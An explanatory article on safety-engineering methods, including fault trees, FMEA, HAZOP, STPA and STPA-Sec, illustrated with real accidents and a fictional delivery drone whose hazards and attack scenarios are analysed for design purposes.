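# Safety-engineering methods for assuring autonomous systems, and their adaptation to AI security

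## Hazards, losses and the older methods of safety analysis

Safety engineering deals with how a machine, plant or organisation could cause harm and what its builders can do about it. Engineers developed methods specifically for this work after the Second World War, chiefly in missile programmes, civil aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power. They later applied those methods to software and to autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Researchers are now adapting them to AI, where part of the system has learned its behaviour from data and an attacker may try to use that behaviour to cause harm.

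Assurance means justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe or secure, and also the work that produces that confidence. Developers often present the grounds for their confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The argument divides its main claim into smaller claims until each is supported by something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test record or a hazard analysis.

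### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, leaked data or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Engineers distinguish the two because they can usually control the state of their system but can seldom control the weather, traffic or bystanders around it.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The open doors were the hazard and the deaths were the loss. The hazard led to the loss because of the ship's speed, the shallow water and an undivided car deck, which let the incoming water run to one side. Leveson (2016) points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with open bow doors a few years earlier and arrived without incident, but a safety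 engineer still counts that voyage as hazardous.

The same book defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Security concerns losses that somebody causes on purpose. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear industry, reproduces a definition of software security as the ability to prevent unauthorised, undesired and unsafe intrusions, which become a safety matter when they can affect safety functions. An intruder who opens a valve can cause the same flood as a worn seal, but the seal fails at a random time, while the intruder can wait until a flood would do the most damage.

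### Reliable parts and a lost spacecraft

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A part or a whole system fails when it cannot perform its intended function. Both definitions refer to a specification, so a part that meets a bad specification has not failed.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, so that the software could cut the descent engines at once and keep the lander from tipping over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and ground tests showed that the jolt could trigger a false touchdown signal lasting some hundredths of a second. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and registered a landing after two positive readings in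 a row. It would have stored the false result and shut the engines down at 40 metres, where it began to act on touchdown signals. Casani (2000), who chaired the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, put the impact at about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4, in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The board called the evidence for this account compelling, but the lander had sent no data during its descent, so other causes remained possible.

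In a lecture on the classical techniques, Thomas (2015) presents the case as one in which no component failed, but Casani told Congress that the software's protection against early signals "was not properly implemented". The disagreement is about which document counts as the specification. The requirements for the whole system barred any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. Engineers left that sentence out when they wrote the separate software requirements, and neither document mentioned the false signal. The software met its own requirements, and a second computer running the same program would have shut the engines down just as early.

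Safety and reliability can also conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a pressure tank: a stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. A machine that stops at the slightest irregularity is unreliable but safe, as long as stopping is harmless.

### Missiles, aircraft, reactors and chemical plants

The American missile programmes showed the danger of judging a system's safety by its parts. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) reports that on the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s, each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of a particular component or subsystem, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole. According to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18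 months of the fleet entering service. In one silo, the designers had sized the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it but had not considered lowering one, and the drive failed in the last five feet of the descent. The Air Force issued its first specification for system safety in 1962, and the Department of Defense followed with a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in June 1969.

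Rausand (2005) dates the first use of fault tree analysis (FTA) to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories studied the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing improved the technique and was using it on civil aircraft by about 1966. In 1970 the US aviation regulator wrote failure probabilities into its rules for large aircraft, which spread the technique further.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) records that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and that this discouraged the agency from numerical risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident of 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and other methods that don't use probabilities. The same handbook dates the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment from the Three Mile Island accident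 of 1979. That is probably too late, since the US nuclear regulator had been running a course on system safety and reliability since 1975. The course manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), became the leading technical reference on fault tree analysis.

Chemical companies worried instead about fire, explosion and toxic release, hazards that had hardly changed in decades. Insurers shaped their safety work more than governments did. The industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which other industries, including nuclear power, have since adopted.

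### Fault trees, failure modes and guide words

A small invented plant illustrates all three methods. Its reactor vessel overheats unless cooling water reaches it. Either of its two pumps can supply enough water, but both run on the same power supply.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to its causes through logic gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate only if all of them do. The analyst stops at basic events, which the tree does not break down further. Here the top event is "no cooling water reaches the vessel". An OR gate beneath it joins "the power supply fails" to "both pumps fail", and an AND gate beneath "both pumps fail" joins the failures of pump A and pump B. The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that cause the top event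 but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, the failure of the power supply alone and the failure of both pumps together. If a cut set has only one member, that single failure is enough to cause the top event, and the analyst can find it without knowing any failure probabilities.

Suppose that over a month the power supply has a 0.001 chance of failing and each pump a 0.01 chance, and that the failures are independent. The AND gate multiplies:

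0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The OR gate adds, and subtracts the overlap so as not to count it twice:

0.001 + 0.0001 − (0.001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

Halving the failure probability of both pumps would lower the total by about 7 per cent, while halving that of the power supply would lower it by about 45 per cent, so an engineer with money for one improvement would do better to spend it on the power supply. Fault trees grow quickly, and in Teikari's example a system of two pumps, each of which can fail in four ways, already has 16 minimal cut sets. If every basic event has a probability of 0.01, the probability of the top event is about 0.0016 (the review gives 0.148, which is an arithmetic error).

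FMEA works from the bottom up. The team lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then traces the effect of every failure on the system. Many worksheets also score each failure from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it in time, and multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number". A seized bearing in pump A might score 4 for severity, because pump B takes over, with 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, giving a product of 40. A power supply failure might score 9, 2 and 3, giving 54, so the team would address it first. The scores are rankings, so multiplying them can mislead. For example, a catastrophe scored 10, 2 and 2 gets the same number as a nuisance scored 2, 10 and 2. The usual worksheet also considers failures one at a time, so it omits the loss of both pumps together.

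HAZOP starts from the design intent, which is what each section of the plant should do. A team from several disciplines goes through the drawings and pairs guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each sensible pair is a deviation to discuss. For the pipe into the vessel, "no flow" is the top event of the fault tree. "More temperature" covers a case missing from the tree. In a heatwave, both pumps may run perfectly but deliver water too warm to cool anything. For each deviation, the team records the consequences, causes and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards look inadequate. Teikari expects a study to take several weeks.

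### The chain of events, and the trouble with software

Engineers ordinarily use FTA and FMEA on the assumption that an accident is a chain of events, in which a part or a person fails and each event sets off the next until a loss occurs. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, as such a chain. A worker washes out pipes without first inserting a safety disk. Water leaks into a tank of methyl isocyanate, the tank explodes, a relief valve opens, and the wind carries the gas over a populated area, where it killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. Engineers who can identify the links in a chain can break one with a barrier, an interlock or a spare part, and the book accepts that this works well for a tank that corrodes and bursts.

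However, someone has to decide where the chain of events begins. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged control cables, and the pilot used the engines to steer the aircraft to a landing. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, treated the baggage handler who had closed the door as the start of the chain. It settled for a fix to stop handlers forcing the door shut, although investigators had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974, the same sequence brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

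A chain of events can also leave out causes that the events share. At Bhopal, the refrigeration system, flare tower, vent scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action at the same time. If each had been out of action one day in a hundred, independently of the others, an analyst multiplying the probabilities through an AND gate would expect all five to be out together once in ten billion days. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes the coincidence to long-standing systemic causes, which multiplying separate failure rates does not take into account.

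Software makes these difficulties worse. It does not wear out as a pump does, and Teikari argues that a program is either correct or incorrect, so engineers cannot give it a failure probability and have to drop the numerical half of FTA. This is a little too strict, since testers can estimate how often a program fails on a given mix of inputs, but the estimate no longer holds when the mix changes. FMEA is difficult to apply because there is usually no record of how a piece of software fails, whereas operating experience and manufacturers' data provide one for a valve.

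Redundancy also loses much of its value when the duplicated parts share software. If both pumps in the example run the same control program, and a flaw in it has a 0.001 chance of stopping them together, the fault tree gains another single-event cut set. The top event becomes nearly twice as likely, and better pumps would not reduce this added risk. Leveson reports that this problem slowed the adoption of computers in nuclear plants. The plants' very low calculated accident rates depend on barriers that work on different physical principles and are therefore usually assumed to fail independently.

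The hardest cases are those in which the software does what its authors intended. *Engineering a Safer World* cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors most often came from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system, rather than from mistakes in coding the requirements. An engineer who looks only for broken parts will miss such errors.

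The older methods can be adapted to meet some of this. Teikari describes a Korean project to build a digital protection system for reactors, in which engineers replaced the HAZOP guide words with phrases suited to software, such as a sensor value "within range, but wrong". They applied the phrases to each software module and then used fault trees to locate the errors in the modules that looked defective. The team noticed that the module that shuts the reactor down when coolant flow is low handled impossible sensor readings only after finishing all its other logic. They judged that this did not affect safety but suggested moving the check to the front.

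Leveson's own conclusion is harsher. She considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis, and fault trees inadequate if they concentrate on component failure. She is also an advocate for a rival approach, having created the STAMP accident model and STPA, the hazard analysis built on it. The Mars Polar Lander supports her conclusion less clearly than the book suggests. Before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the descent that included a premature touchdown signal. They did not pursue it because the contractor's description of the software and its tests left them with no concerns, but the software did not behave as the contractor intended.

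## How STAMP and STPA work, step by step

Leveson's rival approach is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model in which accidents result from inadequate enforcement of limits on a system's behaviour, whether or not a part has broken. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding such weaknesses in a design before they hurt anyone. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps, whereas the earlier *Engineering a Safer World* numbered two.

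### Safety as a control problem

Safety is an emergent property, meaning it comes from how a system's parts interact. Engineers therefore can't determine whether an aircraft is safe by examining each part separately, as they can when calculating its weight. The handbook gives the example of car ferries in Washington State. A local hire company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on the ferries moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Inspecting the cars and ferries separately would have found nothing wrong, because every device worked as designed.

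People or machines therefore have to keep the interactions within limits. Each limit, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, is a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard. The people and machines that enforce the constraints form a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers direct a flight crew, the crew sets the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Commands, called control actions in STAMP, go down the hierarchy, and feedback comes back up. Regulators and airline managers sit above the crew, and their laws and procedures count as controls in STAMP, as do interlocks and spare pumps. Component failure can still cause an accident, but it is only one of the ways control can break down.

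In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics writer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system.

### How a wrong process model causes an accident

In STAMP, a controller's process model is its representation of the state of the thing it controls. A human controller's process model consists of beliefs, while software's consists of stored values, such as a variable that records whether an aircraft is on the ground. The controller chooses commands based on its process model, so a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command when the model is wrong.

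When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, its software and its pilots both had wrong process models. Thrust reversers slow the aircraft after touchdown, and the software blocks them in flight, where they would be dangerous. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software still recorded the aircraft as airborne and kept the reversers shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated forwards instead and hit a highway embankment. According to Leveson and Thomas, no component failed.

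Two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed in December 2024 because of the opposite error. False readings from a laser altitude sensor led the software to register a landing, and the drones cut their motors at 217 and 183 feet above a test range in Oregon, four minutes apart. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reported that the previous model also had two switches that touched the ground, and that two of the three sensors had to agree. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the old arrangement would have prevented the crashes. The article also blamed rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its final report that there had been none in the area. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in much the same way. Whether or not an engineer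 calls a false reading a failure, STAMP directs attention to why the software could stop the motors because of it.

A process model can also go wrong without any false reading, if the controller records a command as carried out as soon as it sends it. Leveson (2024), in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, describes a pressurised system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. The operator tells the software to open the first valve. The software sends the command and records the valve as open, but the valve has stuck. The software reports that the valve is open, so the operator leaves the backup shut, and the system explodes. A fault tree that only joined the failures of the two valves through an AND gate would miss this accident, because the second valve works.

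### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

A fictional delivery drone illustrates the four steps. It lands in a customer's garden, leaves a parcel and flies home. A learned detector, a program trained on aerial photographs, uses the drone's camera images to classify the landing spot as clear or not. Amazon describes a similar real drone that scans the ground with cameras and radar for people, animals, obstacles and awkward terrain. The company requires a small clear area around the delivery point before the drone descends.

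The analysts first ask the stakeholders which losses they want to prevent, which here are death or injury (L-1), damage to the drone or other property (L-2) and a failed delivery (L-3). The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses and restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The drone comes too close to a person, animal or obstacle | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: The drone must keep a set distance from people, animals and obstacles |
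| H-2: The drone is in the air without enough power for controlled flight | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-2: The drone must keep enough power for a controlled landing |
| H-3: The drone touches down outside the agreed spot, or too fast | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-3: The drone must touch down inside the agreed spot and below a set speed |

Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards, each describing the state of the whole system. "The detector misses a child" does not belong on the list because it is one possible cause of H-1, and a team that wrote it down now might never look for the other causes. They also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the drone comes too close to someone, it must detect this and move away.

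Choosing the losses already involves judgement. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024), an analysis of a real experimental drone, lists damage to reputation, the loss of future testing and the loss of test data among its losses, but has no separate entry for injury to a person.

### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram that shows who or what commands each part of a system and what feedback each part returns. For the landing phase, the same information fits in a table.

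| Part | Commands it gives | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Start delivery, abort | Position, battery charge and flight status |
| Flight software | Descend, hover, climb, release parcel, cut motors | The operator's commands; altitude, position and charge from the aircraft; "clear" or "not clear" from the detector |
| Detector | None | Camera images |
| Aircraft | None | The flight software's commands |

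An entry means only that a channel exists. The analysts do not assume that a command will arrive, or that anyone will obey it.

This first sketch shows a design flaw. The operator can abort a landing but receives no picture of the ground, so cannot know when to abort. In Ashby's terms, the operator can affect the system but cannot observe the relevant part of its state. The designers could send the operator the camera images, or stop relying on the operator to catch a bad landing.

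Another team might draw the detector as a controller, since its reports largely determine where the drone lands. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes usually do little harm. If the analysts treat a command as feedback, they will not examine it in step 3, but they should still find any problem with it in step 4, when they ask how feedback could be missing or wrong.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

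An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. For each command, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe in each of these ways. In the table for "descend", the flight software is the controller throughout, and the drone keeps descending for as long as the software gives the command.

| Type | Unsafe control actions for "descend" |
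|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The software does not give "descend" over a clear spot when the battery has only enough charge left to land [H-2]<br>UCA-2: The software does not give "descend" when another aircraft is closing in from above [H-1] |
| Provided | UCA-3: The software gives "descend" when a person, animal or obstacle is in the landing spot [H-1]<br>UCA-4: The software gives "descend" at too high a speed when the drone is near the ground [H-3] |
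| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-5: The software gives "descend" too early, before the drone is over the agreed spot [H-3]<br>UCA-6: The software gives "descend" too late, when the charge is already too low for a controlled landing [H-2]<br>UCA-7: The software gives "descend" out of order, before the detector has checked the spot [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-8: The software stops "descend" too soon and leaves the drone hovering at head height beside people [H-1]<br>UCA-9: The software applies "descend" too long, after a person or animal has entered the spot [H-1] |

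Every entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context must be the true state of the world. UCA-3 should not say "when the software wrongly has the spot recorded as clear", because that describes one cause of the problem and leaves out the other causes. The analysts also assume the worst about any conditions the entry doesn't state. UCA-7 does no harm if the garden is empty, and a safeguard might catch UCA-3, but both stay in the table because no designer would want the software to behave that way.

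The size of a command can matter as much as whether it is given, as in UCA-4. *RL-STPA* (2026) analyses a drone whose controller learned by trial and error, and includes a similar example, an obstacle-avoidance command that is too weak.

Two entries in the table can also conflict. In February 2025, Amazon staff in Oregon tested how a delivery drone makes a contingency landing by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying a second drone over the first. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the delivery drone detected the aircraft above it, descended and hit the cart. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and fell to the ground. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. Withholding "descend" would have been UCA-2, and giving it was UCA-3. The invented drone would face the same conflict because neither climbing nor hovering would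 take it away from the other aircraft. It therefore needs a sixth command, for moving sideways.

The analysts finish the step by turning each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. UCA-3 becomes "The flight software must not give 'descend' when a person, animal or obstacle is in the landing spot."

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario is an account of why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not be carried out. Leveson and Thomas list four groups of reasons why an unsafe control action might occur: the controller itself may break down, its decision rules may be flawed, another controller may give it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analysts must also explain why.

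In one scenario for UCA-3, a child in dark clothes is lying in the shade of a hedge. The detector, which was trained on very few photographs of people lying down, reports "clear". The flight software stores that report and gives the "descend" command. The camera, the detector program and the flight software are all running as their developers built them, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

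This descent violates the constraint from step 3, but the software lacks the information to comply. The designers therefore add a heat camera, which does not depend on the same photographs, and let the drone descend only while both sources report a clear spot. The team can trace the heat camera back through the scenario to UCA-3, H-1 and L-1, and anyone who later wants to remove it to save weight can look up why it is there. Amazon says its drone has a separate computer that monitors the main flight control program and can hand over to a backup controller. Such a monitor would not help the child unless it had its own view of the ground, because the flight program would be behaving normally.

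The new design also needs analysing. On a hot afternoon, sunlit paving might look like a warm body on the heat camera. The software would then keep the drone hovering over an empty patio until the battery ran low, which is UCA-1.

In the other kind of scenario, the controller gives the right command, but the command has no effect. A dog runs into the garden and the software orders a climb, but a cold battery cannot supply enough current and the drone keeps sinking. An attacker could cause either kind of scenario, for instance by tampering with the detector's report on its way to the flight software.

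Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "camera fails" or "battery cold", instead of writing scenarios. A team that does this is doing FMEA again and will miss combinations of causes.

### How the work grows, and where judgement enters

The flight software's five original commands give 5 × 4 = 20 table cells. A few will stay empty. For example, "cut motors" takes effect at once, so it cannot last too long. Analysts must also consider each cell in different contexts. If they allow for just three yes-or-no conditions (whether the spot is clear, whether the wind is strong and whether the battery is low), each cell has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible contexts, making 160 combinations. If a quarter of those are hazardous and each has five plausible causes, the team has 40 unsafe control actions and 200 scenarios to analyze. A fourth condition would double these numbers, which also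 exclude the operator's two commands and the new sideways command.

Analysts reduce the work by starting with broad commands and merging contexts whose differences don't matter. Some also rank the results. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a ranking method for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. It cites a 2021 paper that used the risk priority number from FMEA for the same purpose, but that number is as misleading in STPA as it is in FMEA.

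Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is reasonable, because a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself or for the circumstances, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time. However, this guarantees only that the table has a place for every type of unsafe action. Analysts still have to think of the contexts in which each type could occur, and a controller missing from the control structure has no table. In November 2025, an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable as it took off from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas, according to FLYING. A table for the "climb" command has a place for that accident, but somebody has to think of a thin cable and ask whether the drone can detect it.

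Nobody can prove that an STPA is complete, because analysts can never be certain that they have listed every context and cause. When asked how analysts can know they have found everything, Leveson replied that there are always unknowns and flawed assumptions, as in most engineering analyses. Results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas says proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, with practice on real systems.

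### Leveson's 2026 case and the missing probabilities

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), restated the argument for the chemical industry, where HAZOP is still the usual method. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst. Everyone involved thought this was impossible because tests had once shown the catalyst to be inert, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. As the reaction produced gas, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Because the system had worked as designed, more reliable protection devices would not have prevented the explosion.

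Leveson presents STAMP as an extension of older thinking, since designers still have to control component failures. She departs further from it by defining risk in terms of how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than the probability and severity of failures. She also concedes that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and says the industry needs better tools "even if the answer is not STAMP".

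Engineers who work to numerical targets will find STPA hard to use, because it cannot show that a design meets them. One example target in the aviation guideline ARP 4761 is that an aircraft should lose all wheel braking on fewer than one flight in two million. STPA also cannot show which improvement would reduce the risk most, whereas the fault tree for the two pumps did.

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson replies that the missing likelihood estimates were never reliable. Early in a project there is no detailed design to base them on, and past failure rates are a poor guide to a new system. Software requirements and human confusion have no failure rates, so analysts either leave them out or make the numbers up. She cites the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic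 but improbable. That assessment considered only duplicated hardware and careful software development. Using STPA, Leveson and her colleagues found realistic and fairly likely ways for the same loss to occur.

She suggests ranking the controls by strength instead. The best control eliminates a cause, the next best makes it less likely, the third detects it and limits the harm, and the weakest relies on training and procedures. The drone's designers could eliminate the danger to the child in the shade by lowering parcels on a line from a safe height. The heat camera makes a false "clear" less likely, and repeated checks on the way down would let the drone climb away. The weakest control would be a leaflet asking customers to keep their children indoors.

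The ranking helps a team choose between designs before there is anything to test, but it does not measure how much safer one design is than another. A heat camera that misses one child in ten ranks the same as one that misses one in ten thousand. Leveson acknowledges that the method assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, and that engineers can still calculate the benefit of redundancy for critical hardware. The drone's builders could therefore use a fault tree for its motors and battery alongside STPA. They would still have no figure for injuries per million deliveries, because that rate also depends on how often the detector is wrong in gardens it has not encountered before.

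## Adding an attacker: STPA-Sec and its variants

STPA's loss scenarios can include deliberate harm, such as tampering with the drone detector's report, but the method gives analysts little help in identifying it. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended the method to losses caused deliberately and called the result STPA-Sec. The US Defense Department has applied a modified version, according to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*.

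### Losses before threats

Security teams often begin by working out who might attack, why and by what route, and then put barriers such as firewalls and encryption along the likely routes. Young and Leveson argue for starting with the system instead, because defenders control its design but know little about their attackers and have hardly any influence over them. A team that guesses wrong about the attacker may build a good defence against an attack that never happens.

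Analysts using STPA-Sec first agree on the losses, as in STPA, and then identify vulnerabilities, which take the place of hazards. A vulnerability here is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. Security engineers more often use the word for a specific flaw in a product, such as a bug that lets a stranger log in.

Young and Leveson describe this as a move from tactics to strategy. Tactics are ways of carrying out a particular action, such as guarding a network. Strategy concerns lasting advantage, which for an engineer means deciding which services must continue and which outcomes the design must prevent. A nuclear power plant's strategic goal is to produce power without releasing radioactivity, whether the danger comes from a worn valve or a saboteur. A team that starts with the network might secure it well but never consider whether the plant could shut down safely without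 it. Yu (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compares the approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

One design change can also address many threats at once, including insiders and attacks nobody has invented yet. If the delivery drone lowers parcels on a line from a safe height, deceiving its detector no longer brings the blades near a child, whoever the attacker is. Young and Leveson expect a system to have far fewer vulnerabilities than threats. That is plausible, but partly because analysts deliberately keep the list of system states short. There may still be a great many ways to reach each state.

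Their example of a successful attack is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In their reading, the automated controller had a false record of the centrifuges' speed and ordered them to speed up when they were already at their maximum. Stuxnet would then resemble the Tupolev accident in Moscow, except that someone deliberately falsified the feedback.

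This reading simplifies the attack. Stuxnet's code ran inside the industrial controllers and sent its own speed commands to the centrifuges, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. In STPA's terms, the attackers had replaced the controllers' decision rules and falsified the operators' process model. This matters for design because a better speed sensor helps a controller that is working from a false reading, but not one that attackers have reprogrammed. A separate device that limits the speed would help in both cases.

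When Young and Leveson made this argument, they had only early case studies to support it. They expected to finish a formal comparison with red teams (people who attack a system to test it) by spring 2014.

### What changes in the procedure

The first three steps change only in vocabulary. In step 4, analysts write loss scenarios that include deliberate actions as well as accidents. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, proposed guide words for this step, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of a feedback path.

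Because the steps are shared, a team can analyse accidents and attacks together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Inclusive Model Based Systems Engineering Project 1* (2026) does this for MARVEL, a small test reactor whose Stirling engines turn heat into electricity. Operators can stop the engines by hand or over a network from the control room. The analysts found six unsafe control actions for the command "Engine STOP". These could damage the engines, trip the reactor, or cause overcooling that would subject the reactor's components to thermal shock.

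The earlier analysis needs little change to account for an attacker, as the delivery drone's "descend" command shows. Suppose the flight software gets its position from satellite signals, and customers mark the agreed delivery spot with a printed marker on the ground. An attacker with a radio transmitter broadcasts false satellite signals. The software records the drone as being over the customer's lawn when it is over the road, and gives the "descend" command. The table already lists this as UCA-5, a descent that begins before the drone is over the agreed spot.

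The second attack needs no electronics. A thief copies the marker and lays the copy behind a neighbouring house. The drone lands there, which is UCA-5 again, and the customer loses the parcel. A more malicious attacker could put a copy where a person is asleep in the grass and hope the detector misses them, which would lead to UCA-3.

Each attack has an accidental counterpart. Satellite signals can bounce off a tall building and give a false position, and wind can carry a marker over a fence. The designers could guard against all four cases with one constraint: the software must not give the "descend" command unless the satellite position and the marker both match the address on the order. STPA-Sec is best suited to cases like this, where the designers can add a constraint without knowing whether wind or theft is the bigger problem.

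### Attackers who adapt

The same check is much weaker against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose that the satellite position and the marker are each wrong in one delivery in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both are wrong together in one delivery in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Even then, the two errors would have to point to the same wrong place to pass the check. But a thief who knows about the check lays a false marker and transmits a false position to match it. If the thief has the equipment, the chance that the position is false when the marker is false rises from one in a thousand to close to certain.

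Worst-case reasoning remains useful here because attackers try to bring about the worst conditions. It is enough to show that the drone must not descend over a road. Showing that a particular safeguard is strong enough also requires knowing what attackers can do, what resources they would need and what they would try next. For example, the defenders of Yu's castle would need to know how long the enemy's ladders were before deciding how high to build the wall.

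Medical devices show how much of this knowledge an analysis may need. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a glucose meter sends a reading to the patient's phone every few minutes. The phone passes it to a learned program in the cloud, which predicts the insulin dose. An attacker who intercepts the Bluetooth signal between meter and phone can change the reading and therefore the dose. The manufacturer can do the early steps of STPA-Sec because it knows the device and how doctors use it. The later steps require security expertise, because patients may connect meters and phones from many companies, each with its own flaws. Analysts have to search public databases for those flaws and work out which could corrupt the program's input.

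Young and Leveson bring threats into the analysis only after the team understands which events would matter. They argue for this order of work but don't specify how an analyst should find the threats, a task for which security engineers already had methods.

### Attack trees and STRIDE

An attack tree has the same logic as a fault tree. Its root is the attacker's goal, with AND and OR gates joining the actions that would achieve it. Components fail by chance, but an attacker chooses a branch, so analysts can assign each action a cost instead of a probability. The attacker must cover the cost of every action at an AND gate, but only the least expensive one at an OR gate.

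Suppose that a thief wants the drone to deliver somebody else's parcel. Copying the marker costs $5, a transmitter for false satellite signals costs $300, and tricking an operator out of a password, which would let the thief start a delivery to another address, costs $100. Before the designers add the check between marker and position, the thief needs either the marker or the password:

min(5, 100) = $5

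After they add it, the thief needs both the marker and the transmitter, or else the password:

min(5 + 300, 100) = $100

The check adds $300 to the cost of one route, but the cheapest attack becomes only $95 more expensive, because the thief switches to the password. Improving the check further would not raise the cost of the cheapest attack until the designers also protected the operator's account. The control-strength ranking that Leveson recommends for STPA would not reveal this, because it ranks each control separately.

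STPA-Sec can supply the goals for attack trees, since each unsafe control action is something an attacker might want to cause. Yu cites a 2018 study by Sidhu that combined a modified attack tree with STPA-Sec to analyse autonomous mining systems.

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft, named after the initials of six types of threat. Analysts go through the parts of a system and consider how each type could affect them. Applied to the drone, it might give these results:

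| Type of threat | Example | Possible unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, or using a false identity | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites | "Descend" before the drone is over the agreed spot (UCA-5) |
| Tampering with data or programs | An intruder changes the detector's report from "not clear" to "clear" | "Descend" onto a person (UCA-3) |
| Repudiation, or denying an action | An operator denies having started a delivery, and there is no log | None |
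| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper copies camera images of customers' gardens | None |
| Denial of service | An intruder floods a data link, so a warning from the detector arrives late | "Descend" continues after a person has entered the spot (UCA-9) |
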